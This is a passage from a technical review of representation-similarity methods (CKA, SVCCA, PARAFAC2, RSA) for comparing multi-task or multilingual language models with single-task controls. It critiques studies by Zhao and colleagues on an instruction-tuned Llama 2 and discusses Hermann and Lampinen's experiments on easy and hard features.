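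Word frequency could have a similar effect. A word's embedding changes mainly when the word appears in the training text. Books-specific words are rare, and they appear about equally often per epoch in the training text of $E$ and the Books control because the other categories hardly use them. General words appear in all five categories, so $E$ updates their embeddings far more often than the control does. Books-specific words should therefore stay more similar even if $E$ did not represent them in a special way. At full width the difference is small, with scores of 0.89 for Books-specific words and 0.85 for general ones.

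Zhao and colleagues used their comparison of ten untrained networks to test whether similarity falls with depth simply because each layer adds another nonlinear step. Similarity between the untrained networks fell by 0.139 from the first layer to the last, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across pairs. This drop was much smaller than the 0.428 for $E$ and the Books control.

This makes it unlikely that the architecture alone explains the trained models' decline. But it doesn't test whether later layers moved further from shared starting weights, because the ten untrained networks shared no weights and had not moved. We also can't subtract 0.139 from 0.428 and attribute the rest to domain knowledge, because $E$ and its control began with no gap between layers.

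A better baseline would be two models that start from the same weights and then train on different datasets, neither containing book reviews. If their similarity on book reviews also fell by about 0.43 between the first and last layers, the decline would not come from learning about books. A similar test could use the study's existing models without further training, with the Electronics model serving on the book reviews as a control trained on another task.

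Zhao interprets a similar pattern differently in the thesis's later Llama 2 study. There, the untuned model's early layers closely resemble those of the specialists, and Zhao concludes that fine-tuning changed those layers very little. This interpretation also fits the domain models.

### Thirty-three languages and a shared set of directions

Zhao, Ziser and colleagues (2023), in *A Joint Matrix Factorization Analysis of Multilingual Representations*, studied languages instead of domains. They trained one multilingual model on Wikipedia text in 33 languages and a monolingual control for each language. They cut each language's text to the size of the smallest collection, Hindi, which has about 30 million tokens. All models used the same tokenizer and had 12 layers with 768 units each.

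The models differed in more than the languages they had seen. $E$ had 12 attention heads (parallel attention calculations within each layer), while the controls had eight. $E$ trained on batches of 64 sequences, or about two per language, while each control used batches of eight. If $E$ and a control both trained for the maximum of 150,000 steps, $E$ saw about a quarter as many sequences in the control's language as the control did.

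A separate SVCCA comparison for each language would choose a new set of directions in $E$. If French and Spanish both scored 0.6, the scores wouldn't show whether they relied on the same parts of $E$'s representation. The researchers therefore used PARAFAC2, a method from the 1970s that breaks down many matrices together.

For each language $\ell$, they ran the same words through $E$ and the control, which gives the representation matrices $X_\ell$ and $Y_\ell$. The words came from sentences that linguists had annotated with grammatical features such as case and tense. Next they computed

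$$\Omega_\ell = Y_\ell^\top X_\ell .$$

Each entry of $\Omega_\ell$ measures how strongly one unit in the control and one unit in $E$ vary together across the words. The sum of its squared entries is the numerator of linear CKA. PARAFAC2 then approximates all 33 matrices at once:

$$\Omega_\ell \approx U_\ell \Sigma_\ell V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in $E$'s activation space, and they are the same for every language. $\Sigma_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with one weight per direction, and $U_\ell$ maps the weighted directions onto the control's units. The algorithm fits these matrices by minimising the total squared error over all languages. To get a unique solution, it also requires $U_\ell^\top U_\ell$ to be the same for every language.

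The diagonal of $\Sigma_\ell$ is the language's signature. With only two directions, for example, the signatures might be (0.5, 0.1) for French, (0.4, 0.1) for Spanish and (0.1, 0.2) for Chinese. French and Spanish rely on the two directions in nearly the same proportions, so the cosine between their signatures is above 0.99, compared with 0.61 for French and Chinese.

Zhao and colleagues also average each signature into a single number, here 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, and treat a high average as a sign that $E$ represents the language well. This is less reliable than comparing the proportions, because the covariance in $\Omega_\ell$ depends on the size of the activations. Unless the researcher rescales the activations first, a control whose activations are twice as large will give a signature twice as large. CKA and CCA both correct for this. Comparing proportions also avoids the problem, because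 doubling a signature doesn't change its cosine with another.

### What the signatures look like across layers and languages

The average signature generally fell with depth, as similarity had in the domain study. The decline was statistically significant in 28 of the 33 languages after correction for multiple tests. The differences between languages were smallest at layer 6. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that $E$ brings the languages into a common, language-neutral space in its middle layers.

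Zhao's thesis concludes that generalists consistently diverge from specialists in lower layers and converge with them in upper layers. This is surprising because, in the domain and language studies, the overall scores are highest in the lower layers and fall towards the output.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a public version of XLM-R, a multilingual model of the same design trained on far more text, while keeping their own monolingual controls. The trend was similar in the middle layers, but the values at the embedding and final layers were very low. If the original models shared starting weights, as those in the domain study did, this would help explain why their embedding layers matched so well. A difference in activation scale could have the same effect.

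Chinese and Japanese had lower average signatures than most other languages. To test whether their writing systems were responsible, the researchers converted both to the Latin alphabet and retrained the models. The signatures of the two languages then moved closer to the rest in every layer except the embedding layer. Changing the writing system directly gives better evidence than a correlation, but it also let Chinese and Japanese share more tokens with languages such as English, so shared vocabulary may explain part of the change.

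The researchers also grouped languages by the cosine distance between their signatures. The resulting tree mostly placed Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages with their relatives. One exception was Dutch, which appeared beside Hindi and away from German and English in the tree for layer 6. Since the tree uses the proportions within each signature, it supports the claim that related languages rely on similar directions in $E$, but it doesn't measure $E$'s knowledge of any of them.

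### When a language has little training data

To simulate a language with little text, Zhao and colleagues cut the data for one language to a tenth and retrained both $E$ and that language's control. They did this separately for English, French, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. The average signatures barely changed for English and French but dropped from 0.3 to nearly 0 for the other three, especially after the embedding layer. Unlike those three, English and French had relatives among the 33 languages, so the researchers conclude that related languages in the training data help $E$ represent a language with little text.

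Retraining the control makes the drop harder to interpret. A Korean control trained on only 3 million tokens may have learned little Korean, so even a multilingual model that had learned Korean well might not resemble it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the English and French controls had their data cut just as much. But five languages are too few to isolate the effect of having related languages. Korean also has its own script, for instance, and English names and phrases appear in Wikipedia articles in many languages.

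The researchers then sampled the reduced language more often when training $E$. Their formula gives a language with a tenth of the usual data about half the sampling weight of any other, instead of a tenth. This improved the signatures only slightly, perhaps because $E$ learns little from repeating a small amount of text, or because the control was still weak. Comparing the reduced $E$ with the original full-data control, which already existed, would help separate these explanations.

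### Signatures and benchmark scores

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether signatures predict performance on XTREME, a benchmark of nine tasks in many languages. They correlated each language's average signature in the last layer with published scores for four multilingual models. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.96 and were generally highest for XLM-R, whose design they had used for $E$. The table gives those for XLM-R, along with the correlation that would be significant at the 5 per cent level for that number of languages:

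| Task | Languages | Correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences (XNLI) | 12 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS-X) | 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Parts of speech | 22 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 22 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Question answering (XQuAD) | 10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Question answering (MLQA) | 7 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Question answering (TyDiQA) | 6 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
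| Finding translated sentences (BUCC) | 4 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Finding translated sentences (Tatoeba) | 21 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Only three correlations clearly pass the threshold, and PAWS-X is borderline. The correlation of 0.83 looks strongest but is based on four languages, as is the correlation of 0.96 from another model on the same task. The thresholds are also lenient, because they treat the languages as independent when many are closely related.

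The full results for XLM-R don't support the researchers' claim that most tasks correlate best with the final layers, which they consider reasonable because these layers are closest to the output. The correlation for parts of speech is 0.73 at layer 6 and 0.66 at the last layer, and for names it is 0.70 and 0.55. Even the embedding layer gives 0.67 for parts of speech and 0.62 for names. Since that layer doesn't take context into account, the correlations may largely reflect differences in script and vocabulary between languages. Signatures may still help to predict which languages a model will handle well, but these correlations are weak evidence that $E$ learned what each monolingual specialist learned.

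## An instruction-tuned Llama 2 compared with more than 60 single-task models

In 2024, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen turned from studying text domains and languages to studying tasks. They compared an instruction-tuned Llama 2 7B with its single-task counterparts at all 32 layers, then divided the network into three parts. In their account, layers 1 to 9 hold features that serve all tasks, layers 10 to 15 make the representations task-specific, and layers 16 to 32 refine them for the answer.

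The scores are good evidence that instruction tuning and single-task tuning change Llama 2 in similar ways from about layer 10 onwards. It is much less certain that these changes are specific to each task.

### The tasks and the training

The data came from Flan 2021, a collection of more than 60 language datasets rewritten as instructions and sorted into 12 clusters, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Zhao and colleagues trained $E$ on 11 clusters and held out the twelfth, a miscellaneous group that includes mathematics questions. For each dataset, they used ten templates that word the same request differently. One translation template might be "Translate this sentence into French" and another "How would you say this in French?"

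To keep large datasets from dominating, they limited each cluster to 50,000 training examples. They then sampled the datasets in proportion to their size, but counted none as larger than 3,000 examples. A dataset with 300 examples therefore had a tenth the weight of one with 3,000 or 30,000.

$E$ and all the controls started from the untuned Llama 2 and were trained with LoRA at rank 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to 65,536. $E$ therefore had only as many trainable parameters for all its tasks as each specialist had for one.

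$E$ was trained for at most 100,000 steps, with 16 examples per step on each of four processors, or 6.4 million examples in total. Each control was trained for at most 10,000 steps, with 16 examples per step on one processor, or 160,000 in total. Early stopping may have ended either sooner. Divided evenly among about 60 tasks, 6.4 million examples is roughly 107,000 per task. $E$ may therefore have trained on about two-thirds as many examples of each task as that task's control did, and on 40 times as many overall.

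The researchers compared the last token's activations using linear CKA in its standard form, without the correction for small samples.

$E$ learned most of the tasks about as well as the specialists. It scored higher than the specialist on 11 of the 60 test results for tasks in its training mixture. Some of these differences were large. On DPR, a test of what pronouns refer to, $E$ scored 85.12 per cent and the specialist scored 72.53. On such tasks, the specialist is a poor standard for what $E$ should have learned, because $E$ performs the task better.

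### Similarity before instruction tuning

The untuned Llama 2 closely resembled the single-task models in its early layers, and its similarity to them generally fell with depth. In the middle and later layers, similarity varied widely between tasks. It was high for answering factual questions from memory, commonsense reasoning, paraphrase detection and sentiment analysis. It was low for resolving pronouns, reading comprehension, turning structured data into text, summarisation and translation.

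Zhao and colleagues conclude that pre-training already encodes the first group of tasks well but is insufficient for the second. However, the scores directly measure how far each specialist moved from its starting checkpoint. A specialist might move little because the checkpoint could already do the task, or because fine-tuning taught it little. The closed-book question-answering cluster had high scores, but it includes Natural Questions, on which the specialist was right only 31.18 per cent of the time. It is hard to say that pre-training had already encoded that task well.

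A single-task model's representations can also change a lot without the model becoming good at its task. The pronoun cluster had low similarity scores, but it includes WSC273, where the single-task model did slightly worse than guessing.

Answer length may explain part of the pattern. A sentiment specialist trains on answers of a word or two, while a summarisation specialist trains on whole sentences, which give it many more words per example. This explanation fits summarisation, translation and structured data, but not the pronoun tasks, whose answers are short. Testing the untuned model on every task would help to separate these explanations. The paper compares the untuned model's performance with $E$'s only on two general benchmarks, where instruction tuning raised the score from 41.25 to 47.81 on MMLU and from 32.82 to 37.49 on BBH.

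### The evidence for shared layers

For many of the tasks, layers 1 to 9 of $E$ were less similar to the specialists than those of the untuned model were. Zhao and colleagues infer that training on many tasks led $E$ to learn more general representations in these layers, which they call "shared layers".

The specialists had barely changed in these layers, as shown by their high similarity to the untuned checkpoint. Comparing $E$ with a specialist is therefore nearly the same as comparing $E$ with that checkpoint, and the lower scores mainly show that $E$ had moved further from it. CKA is a cosine, and the corresponding angles obey the triangle inequality, which limits how similar $E$ and the checkpoint can be. For example, if a specialist scored 0.98 with the checkpoint and 0.90 with $E$, the angles would be 11.5 and 25.8 degrees. $E$ would then be at least 14.3 degrees from the checkpoint,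 so their CKA would be at most 0.97.

$E$ might have moved further because its tasks were more varied or because it trained for longer. A researcher could test this by training one specialist for as long as $E$. If that specialist also moved away from the ordinary specialists in layers 1 to 9, longer training alone could explain the lower scores.

Even if variety is the cause, different representations are not necessarily more general. A researcher could test whether these layers serve many tasks by training small classifiers for several tasks on $E$'s activations and on a specialist's, then comparing their accuracy.

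### The evidence for transition layers

In layers 10 to 15, $E$ was highly similar to all the controls. Zhao and colleagues describe its representations there as almost identical to the controls' and conclude that these layers encode a lot of task-specific information. From layer 16 onwards, the similarity was somewhat lower but still high. For translation and turning structured data into text, it remained high up to the last layer, although the untuned model's scores were low.

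The shared starting weights can't explain a high similarity score on tasks where the untuned model scores low. Suppose the translation specialist scores 0.60 with the checkpoint and 0.95 with $E$ at some layer (both numbers are invented). By the same calculation as before, $E$ can score at most 0.82 with the checkpoint, so it has moved away from the checkpoint and closer to the specialist.

The two models might still have changed in similar ways for reasons unrelated to translation. "All control models" means that each control processed inputs from its own task. Neither the paper nor Zhao's thesis reports how similar $E$ was to the sentiment specialist on translation inputs, so we can't calculate the task-specific contrast. If most of the other specialists matched $E$ equally well on these inputs, the transition layers would contain a change common to many kinds of tuning. With 60 tasks,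 running every control on every task's inputs would take 3,600 sets of activations instead of 60.

The boundaries between the groups are also uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues describe how the scores differ by depth but give no statistical rule for placing them after layers 9 and 15. The name "refinement layers" doesn't follow from the scores either. If higher similarity means more task-specific information, the layers after 15, where similarity falls slightly, should hold less of it. Zhao and colleagues instead say that these layers continue to shape the representations for the final prediction, which is plausible given their position in the network but would need separate evidence.

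### Templates and answer style

Instruction templates could produce much of the similarity within a task. If the test inputs use all ten templates, they form ten groups, and the differences between groups may account for much of the variance in the activations. After centering, ten group averages span at most nine directions. Suppose these directions hold half the variance in both $E$ and a specialist, spread evenly, and the models represent them identically. The other half lies in 200 directions in each model, with no overlap between the two models. CKA is then

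$$\frac{9\,(0.5/9)^2}{9\,(0.5/9)^2 + 200\,(0.5/200)^2} \approx 0.96 .$$

The models would score 0.96 even though they had nothing in common in how they represent different sentences within a template.

Templates could also explain why the untuned model scores lower. Before tuning, the model may continue a prompt that ends in a question mark differently from one that ends in a colon. After tuning on translation, it should continue both with a French sentence, so $E$ and the specialist may have learned to ignore the same differences in wording. Recognising a request for translation is part of the task, but it doesn't require any knowledge of French. A researcher could subtract each template's average activation before computing CKA. If the scores remained high, the two models would also represent differences between sentences similarly.

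Answer style is another possible cause. The untuned Llama 2 continues a text, while a model tuned on Flan learns to reply immediately with a label, a sentence or a summary. The last token of the instruction comes just before the reply, so its activations should strongly reflect this change. The low rank of the LoRA corrections makes a shared change more likely, because $E$ can alter the output of each adapted matrix in only eight directions, which dozens of tasks have to share.

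In tasks with only a few possible answers, the activations in the last layers may largely reflect which answer the model is about to give. $E$ and the specialist would then have similar activations because they often choose the same label. This agreement is relevant to whether $E$ can do the task, but comparing the labels would measure it more directly.

### The held-out tasks

The held-out cluster suggests that a general response to instructions does not explain all the similarity. If it did, $E$ should resemble the specialists just as closely on tasks $E$ had never trained on. The paper's text mentions seven held-out tasks, but its tables list six: two sets of conversational questions, grammatical acceptability, word meaning in context, question classification and mathematics.

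Up to layer 12, the untuned model was slightly more similar to the specialists than $E$ was for several of these tasks. $E$'s scores also varied widely between these tasks, whereas its scores for the tasks in its training mixture were consistently high from layer 10 onwards. Zhao and colleagues could therefore identify shared and refinement layers, but no transition layers.

This difference is the study's best evidence that the high scores depend partly on having trained on the task. The evidence is still weak because the held-out tasks are an unusual mixture, and their specialists might have been hard to match even if $E$ had trained on those tasks. A stronger test would hold out one cluster at a time, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and compare each cluster's scores with those from a model that had trained on it.

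$E$ performed well below the specialists on question classification (57.05 per cent against 80.25) and word meanings (56.47 against 70.77), as it did on grammar and mathematics. The gap was smallest on one of the conversational question sets, where $E$ scored 66.60 and the specialist 73.93. This may be because several of $E$'s training tasks also involved answering questions about a passage.

The paper concludes that the layer division does not generalise to unseen tasks. Zhao's thesis keeps this result but calls the division "consistent" and treats it as evidence that generalist models create "quasi-independent subspaces" for different data. The layer scores can't establish that such subspaces exist, because each score compares $E$ with a specialist on a single task and doesn't show whether translation and summarisation use different directions within $E$.

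### Principal components and task clusters

Zhao and colleagues looked for further signs of a transition by counting the principal components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance for each model. The average counts for $E$ and the untuned model were similar in layers 1 to 9, but from layer 10 onwards the average was higher for $E$. They interpret this as a sign that $E$ holds more complex task-specific information.

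The number of components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance can increase without any new information. Suppose one direction has a variance of 990 and another 1,000 directions have 0.01 each. The first direction alone explains 99 per cent, so the count is 1. If tuning halves the activations along that direction, its variance falls to 247.5 and the count rises to 744, although nothing else has changed. Tuning might have this effect if it reduced a large difference between templates.

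If $E$ and the specialists both spread their variance more widely in these layers, small-sample bias could also explain part of their higher similarity. Recomputing the scores with debiased CKA would test this.

They also plotted the inputs with t-SNE, a method for placing high-dimensional points on a flat map while keeping close neighbours together where possible. In layer 1, the task clusters were similarly distinct in both models. Between layers 10 and 15, $E$'s clusters became more distinct than the untuned model's, and more distinct still in layers 20 and 32.

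These plots support the claim that $E$ distinguishes more clearly between kinds of task. But the tasks also differ in their texts and templates, and a model could separate translation from sentiment analysis by recognising the wording of the request. A better test would ask the model to translate a film review in one prompt and judge the same review's sentiment in another, so that any separation came from the instruction. That separation would still not show how well $E$ could do either task.

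### Reading difficulty and data size

In the 2022 study of text domains, larger models had seemed to preserve more specialist information for domain-specific words. Zhao and colleagues looked for something similar here, using reading difficulty as a substitute for specialised vocabulary. The Flesch–Kincaid grade rises with the length of sentences and the number of syllables per word. The Coleman–Liau index uses the number of characters per word instead of syllables. They correlated both measures, and the size of each dataset, with the CKA scores at every layer:

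| Layer | Flesch–Kincaid, untuned | Flesch–Kincaid, $E$ | Coleman–Liau, $E$ | Data size, untuned | Data size, $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 12 | −0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.34 | −0.09 |
| 15 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
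| 32 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.39 | −0.11 | −0.27 |

For $E$, the correlation with the Flesch–Kincaid grade rises from 0.11 at layer 10 to 0.38 at layer 15. Zhao and colleagues say on a poster about the study that the correlation peaks at layer 15, but in their figures it is highest at layers 17 and 20, where it reaches 0.43. They take the rise as further evidence that $E$ encodes task-specific information in the transition layers. They contrast this with the untuned model, where the correlation is much weaker.

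The rise in these layers isn't unique to instruction tuning. The untuned model's correlation rises from −0.18 at layer 12 to 0.16 at layer 15, an increase of 0.34, which is larger than $E$'s increase of 0.27 between layers 10 and 15. Both comparisons use the same specialists, so a change in the specialists at this depth may contribute to both increases. $E$'s correlation is still higher overall.

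Reading difficulty is also an indirect measure of task-specific vocabulary, because texts with long sentences can score as difficult even if all their words are common. News articles, which appear in several of the summarisation datasets, may also be harder to read than film reviews, so the correlation might mostly reflect differences between clusters.

The tasks include eight translation datasets and eleven summarisation datasets, so they are far from independent. With 60 independent tasks, a correlation of 0.38 would be significant at the 5 per cent level, where the threshold is about 0.25. If only the 11 training clusters counted as independent, the threshold would be about 0.60, and none of the correlations would reach it. Checking whether harder datasets score higher within the same cluster would be more informative.

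Zhao and colleagues report no clear correlation between data size and similarity, and conclude that the number of inputs does not affect CKA. Most of the correlations are small, but those for the untuned model at layer 1 (0.46) and for $E$ at layer 6 (0.43) are among the largest in the table. If the tasks were independent, the first would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 32 layers in two models, and the second would be borderline.

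Neither correlation has an obvious explanation. Small-sample bias should make scores higher for small datasets, which would give a negative correlation. $E$ does have weak negative correlations from layer 11 onwards. But the bias falls nonlinearly as inputs are added, so a linear correlation can easily miss it. Recomputing CKA on random subsets of 100, 500 and 2,000 inputs from one large dataset would test the effect of sample size directly.

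### Other ways of locating task-relevant layers

Zhao and colleagues note that their division broadly agrees with earlier work on BERT, which found general features in lower layers and more task-specific ones in upper layers. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 2 changes most at almost the same depth as the proposed transition layers, but its results suggest a different interpretation.

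They fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, on each of five datasets. They then restored a few neighbouring layers at a time to their state before this fine-tuning and measured the loss. The layers whose restoration raised the loss most were similar across datasets. The rank correlation between datasets averaged 0.82 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.61 for Phi-3-mini, the least consistent model.

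Liu and colleagues also used CKA to compare each layer with its neighbours in the same model before fine-tuning. On all five datasets, the representations in Llama 2 7B Chat shifted markedly between layers 8 and 14 and changed little after layer 15. These shifts predicted which layers fine-tuning would affect most, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.88. (The correlations are negative because a large shift means low similarity between neighbouring layers.)

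Layers 8 to 14 nearly coincide with Zhao's transition layers, so both studies point to an important change in this part of Llama 2. But Liu and colleagues found the shift on every dataset before fine-tuning the model on any of them. This suggests that the depth of the transition is largely a property of the model and may not depend on learning particular tasks. Their finding may not apply fully to Zhao's experiment, which started from the untuned Llama 2. For that model, the same correlations were weak (−0.31 to 0.15).

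Another experiment by Liu and colleagues makes answer style a more plausible explanation. When they removed the strongest principal component from a layer in the region of rapid change, Llama 2 7B Chat dropped its usual answer format on multiple-choice questions and answered directly. Removing the three strongest components made it discuss each option in turn. The same changes at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answers. CKA gives the most weight to these strong components. If $E$ and the specialists have similar strong components in the region of rapid change, they could score high there because they share an answer format. The chat model learned its format from other data, so this explanation would need testing on Zhao's models.

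Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) try to separate the effects of learning a task from those of learning to follow instructions in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*. They work with task vectors, the differences between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Merging several fine-tuned models by adding their task vectors makes the instruction-following parts overlap, which hurts performance. Their method gives more weight to layers that align with the task and less to those that align with instruction following. They report that it works better than earlier methods for combining tasks and for making a model forget one.

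This result supports the idea that layers differ in how much they contribute to particular tasks. It also gives another reason to suspect that specialists share changes mostly unrelated to their individual tasks. However, better merging does not confirm any particular boundary, such as the one between layers 9 and 10.

*Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Learning via Progressive Task-Specific Adaptation*, by Gangwar, Rangi and colleagues, builds a similar assumption into the network itself. It adds small trainable modules that all tasks share in the early layers and that become more task-specific with depth. This design resembles the general account of shared early layers and specialised later ones, except that the change is gradual. The paper doesn't test whether an ordinary instruction-tuned model develops this structure on its own.

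### Limitations and proposed experiments

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on LoRA and a single model, and that they included no programming or other specialised tasks. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is several generations behind current models. In 2025, Zhao still called studying models with hundreds of billions of parameters a critical next step in finding out whether the three groups of layers are a general property of Transformers. He also suggested comparing the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately, which could show where within a layer the models become specialised.

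Zhao's thesis proposes two experiments that would intervene in the network. The first is to freeze the shared layers, fine-tune only the later ones, and see whether performance stays about the same. Freezing 9 of the 32 layers would remove about 28 per cent of the LoRA parameters, assuming they are spread evenly across layers. If the model performed just as well, the changes in $E$'s early layers would not be necessary for learning the tasks, which would weaken the claim that $E$ benefits from more general representations there. Researchers would also need to try freezing nine layers elsewhere, because the network might learn the tasks just as well with any nine frozen.

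One could test the early layers that $E$ learned by freezing them after instruction tuning and training the remaining layers on new tasks. If the frozen layers are more general, this should work better than freezing the untuned model's early layers.

The second experiment is to replace the transition-layer representations for one task with those for another during a run. For example, a researcher could give $E$ the same English paragraph twice, once with a request to translate it and once with a request to summarise it, and copy the activations at layers 10 to 15 from the summary run into the translation run. If $E$ then wrote a summary, that would indicate that those layers carry information about which task to perform. But the ability to translate or summarise could still be elsewhere in the network, including in later layers.

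## Why a similarity score can misstate task knowledge

A multi-task network can perform two tasks equally well, yet have representations very similar to those of one single-task model and very different from those of the other. The opposite error can occur when two layers match even though their networks compute different things. Researchers have produced both errors in small networks whose tasks they designed, so they knew which features each network had to compute.

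### A network trained on an easy task and a hard one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 entries carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other 16 carried a hard feature that no single linear layer can compute, the XOR of two entries, which depends on whether exactly one of them is 1.

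Hermann and Lampinen trained several kinds of network, five of each, and compared their last hidden layers using RSA. Some learned to report both an easy and a hard feature, as the multi-task model $E$ does, and others had a single output. In the easy-only controls, the correct output always matched the easy feature. In the hard-only controls, the easy feature was useless, and the correct output matched the hard feature 90 per cent of the time.

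The networks trained on both features closely resembled the easy-only controls. They were much less similar to the hard-only controls, although they had also learned to report the hard feature. CKA gave a similar pattern.

Untrained networks also resembled the easy-only controls more than the hard-only ones, so part of $E$'s similarity to the easy-only controls probably existed before training. In a related run, a linear readout recovered the easy feature from an untrained network about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

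In this experiment, the task-specific contrast for the hard task would be negative because $E$ is closer to the easy-only control than to the hard-only control. A researcher who relied on this contrast would conclude that $E$ had not learned the hard task.

The hard-only controls were also much less similar to one another than the easy-only controls were. Hermann and Lampinen found a comparable difference in image networks trained to classify an object's shape, texture or colour. Texture was the hardest of the three. These are the average RSA scores for pairs of networks:

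| Networks compared | Mean similarity | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 | 0.394 to 0.420 |
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.615 to 0.632 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 | 0.542 to 0.702 |

Two networks trained only on texture had less similar representations than two untrained networks. Networks trained on the same task were still more alike than networks trained on different tasks, so the scores carry some information about the task. But no single threshold could separate pairs that share task knowledge from pairs that don't. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, the untrained pair would be counted as sharing knowledge and the texture pair would not.

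### Two ways to compute the same feature

Networks can compute a hard feature in several ways, which helps explain why single-task models trained on the same hard task resemble one another so little. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two networks that each compute XOR using two hidden units. Network A has one unit that is active when both inputs are 1 (AND) and another that is active when at least one is (OR). Network B has one unit for each of the two cases in which XOR is true.

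| Inputs | A: AND, OR | B: first only, second only | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A computes the answer by subtracting AND from OR, and network B computes it by adding the activations of its two units. Both networks are always right, but A gives identical activations to the two middle rows, while B gives identical activations to the first and last rows. If we measure dissimilarity by squared distance, the correlation between their RSA tables is −1, the lowest possible value. Their linear CKA is 0.20.

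The two layers share only the XOR direction, which accounts for a third of the variance in each. The other two-thirds lies along the sum of the inputs in A and along their difference in B. No transformation can turn one layer into the other, because each lacks information that the other contains. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that a wide hidden layer probably contains units of both kinds, which would explain why the scores between real networks are low but not negative.

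There is no comparable variety for an easy feature. The simple ways of representing it differ only by a linear transformation.

### What determines how much variance a feature occupies

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured how much of a layer's variance each feature accounts for. They predicted the activations from the feature's value with a linear regression and computed

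$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|\phi(x_i) - \hat\phi_f(x_i)\|^2}{\sum_i \|\phi(x_i)\|^2},$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the centered activation vector for input $i$ and $\hat\phi_f(x_i)$ is the prediction. They fitted the regression on one set of inputs and tested it on another.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic network that learned an easy feature, which it could read directly from the input, and a hard one, whether an odd number of four inputs were 1. The network reached perfect accuracy on both with new inputs. In its last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard feature about 5 per cent. CKA magnifies this tenfold difference, as the earlier two-feature calculation showed.

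The network did use the hard feature. When the researchers moved the activations along that feature's direction, they could reverse the network's answer about it for every input without changing any answer about the easy feature. Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction had the corresponding effect, but required larger movements.

Learning order explains part of the difference in variance. Networks learn easy features first, and the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while it was learning the hard feature. When the researchers trained the network to completion on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

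They then allowed for the different ways a network can represent a hard feature. They predicted the activations from every combination of the inputs the feature depended on, instead of from the feature's value. A large gap remained if the network had learned both features together, but if it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared and sometimes slightly reversed.

The effect of learning order may be relevant to fine-tuned language models. Llama 2 learned many features in pre-training, before it was tuned on any task. If those features dominate the variance in both $E$ and $C_t$, a high CKA score may mostly reflect pre-training.

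How much variance a feature explained also depended on other properties of the training data. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples explained less than equally difficult features present in half. In Transformers that output several features in sequence, those that came earlier generally explained more variance just before the output. Features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject of a sentence, explained more than features with two, such as whether the noun was singular or plural. Near the output, CKA might therefore be more sensitive to the answer in translation, where the first word has many possible values, than in sentiment analysis, where a review's verdict has only two.

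The easier feature doesn't always dominate. In ResNet image networks trained on pictures of single objects, shape explained more variance than colour, even though the networks learned colour first. In simple networks, training with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units) slightly favoured the hard feature by the end. These networks were all small and trained on artificial tasks, so the size of the effect in a model like Llama 2 is unknown.

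### Reading a low score against a hard-task control

A low score between $E$ and the control for a hard task has at least three possible explanations. $E$ may not have learned the task, it may represent the relevant feature with little variance, or it may compute the feature differently from the control.

The ceiling from a second seed of the control helps with the last of these, but a score at or above it is not evidence that $E$ has learned the task. In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on several easy tasks with networks trained on several hard tasks on the same inputs. The hard-task networks were more similar to the easy-task networks than to one another, even though the easy-task networks could not do the hard tasks.

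A better baseline is the model trained on every task except the hard one, which with only two tasks is simply the easy-only control. The researcher would test whether $E$ is more similar to the hard-only control than the easy-only network is:

$$\text{sim}(E, C_{\text{hard}}) > \text{sim}(C_{\text{easy}}, C_{\text{hard}})$$

Both scores may be low, but a consistent difference across seeds would show that training on the hard task had some effect, though it might not show that $E$ computes the hard feature. Hermann and Lampinen found that training partly suppresses features that a task doesn't need, and that networks trained on one task were less similar to networks trained on another than to untrained networks. $E$ could therefore score higher just because it kept information about the hard task's inputs that the easy-only network suppressed. Including an untrained network in the comparison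 would help check this.

### High similarity without the same computation

In the 2024 experiments, two networks that each computed two hard features could be less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. A researcher looking for the most similar network would therefore sometimes choose one that computed entirely different features.

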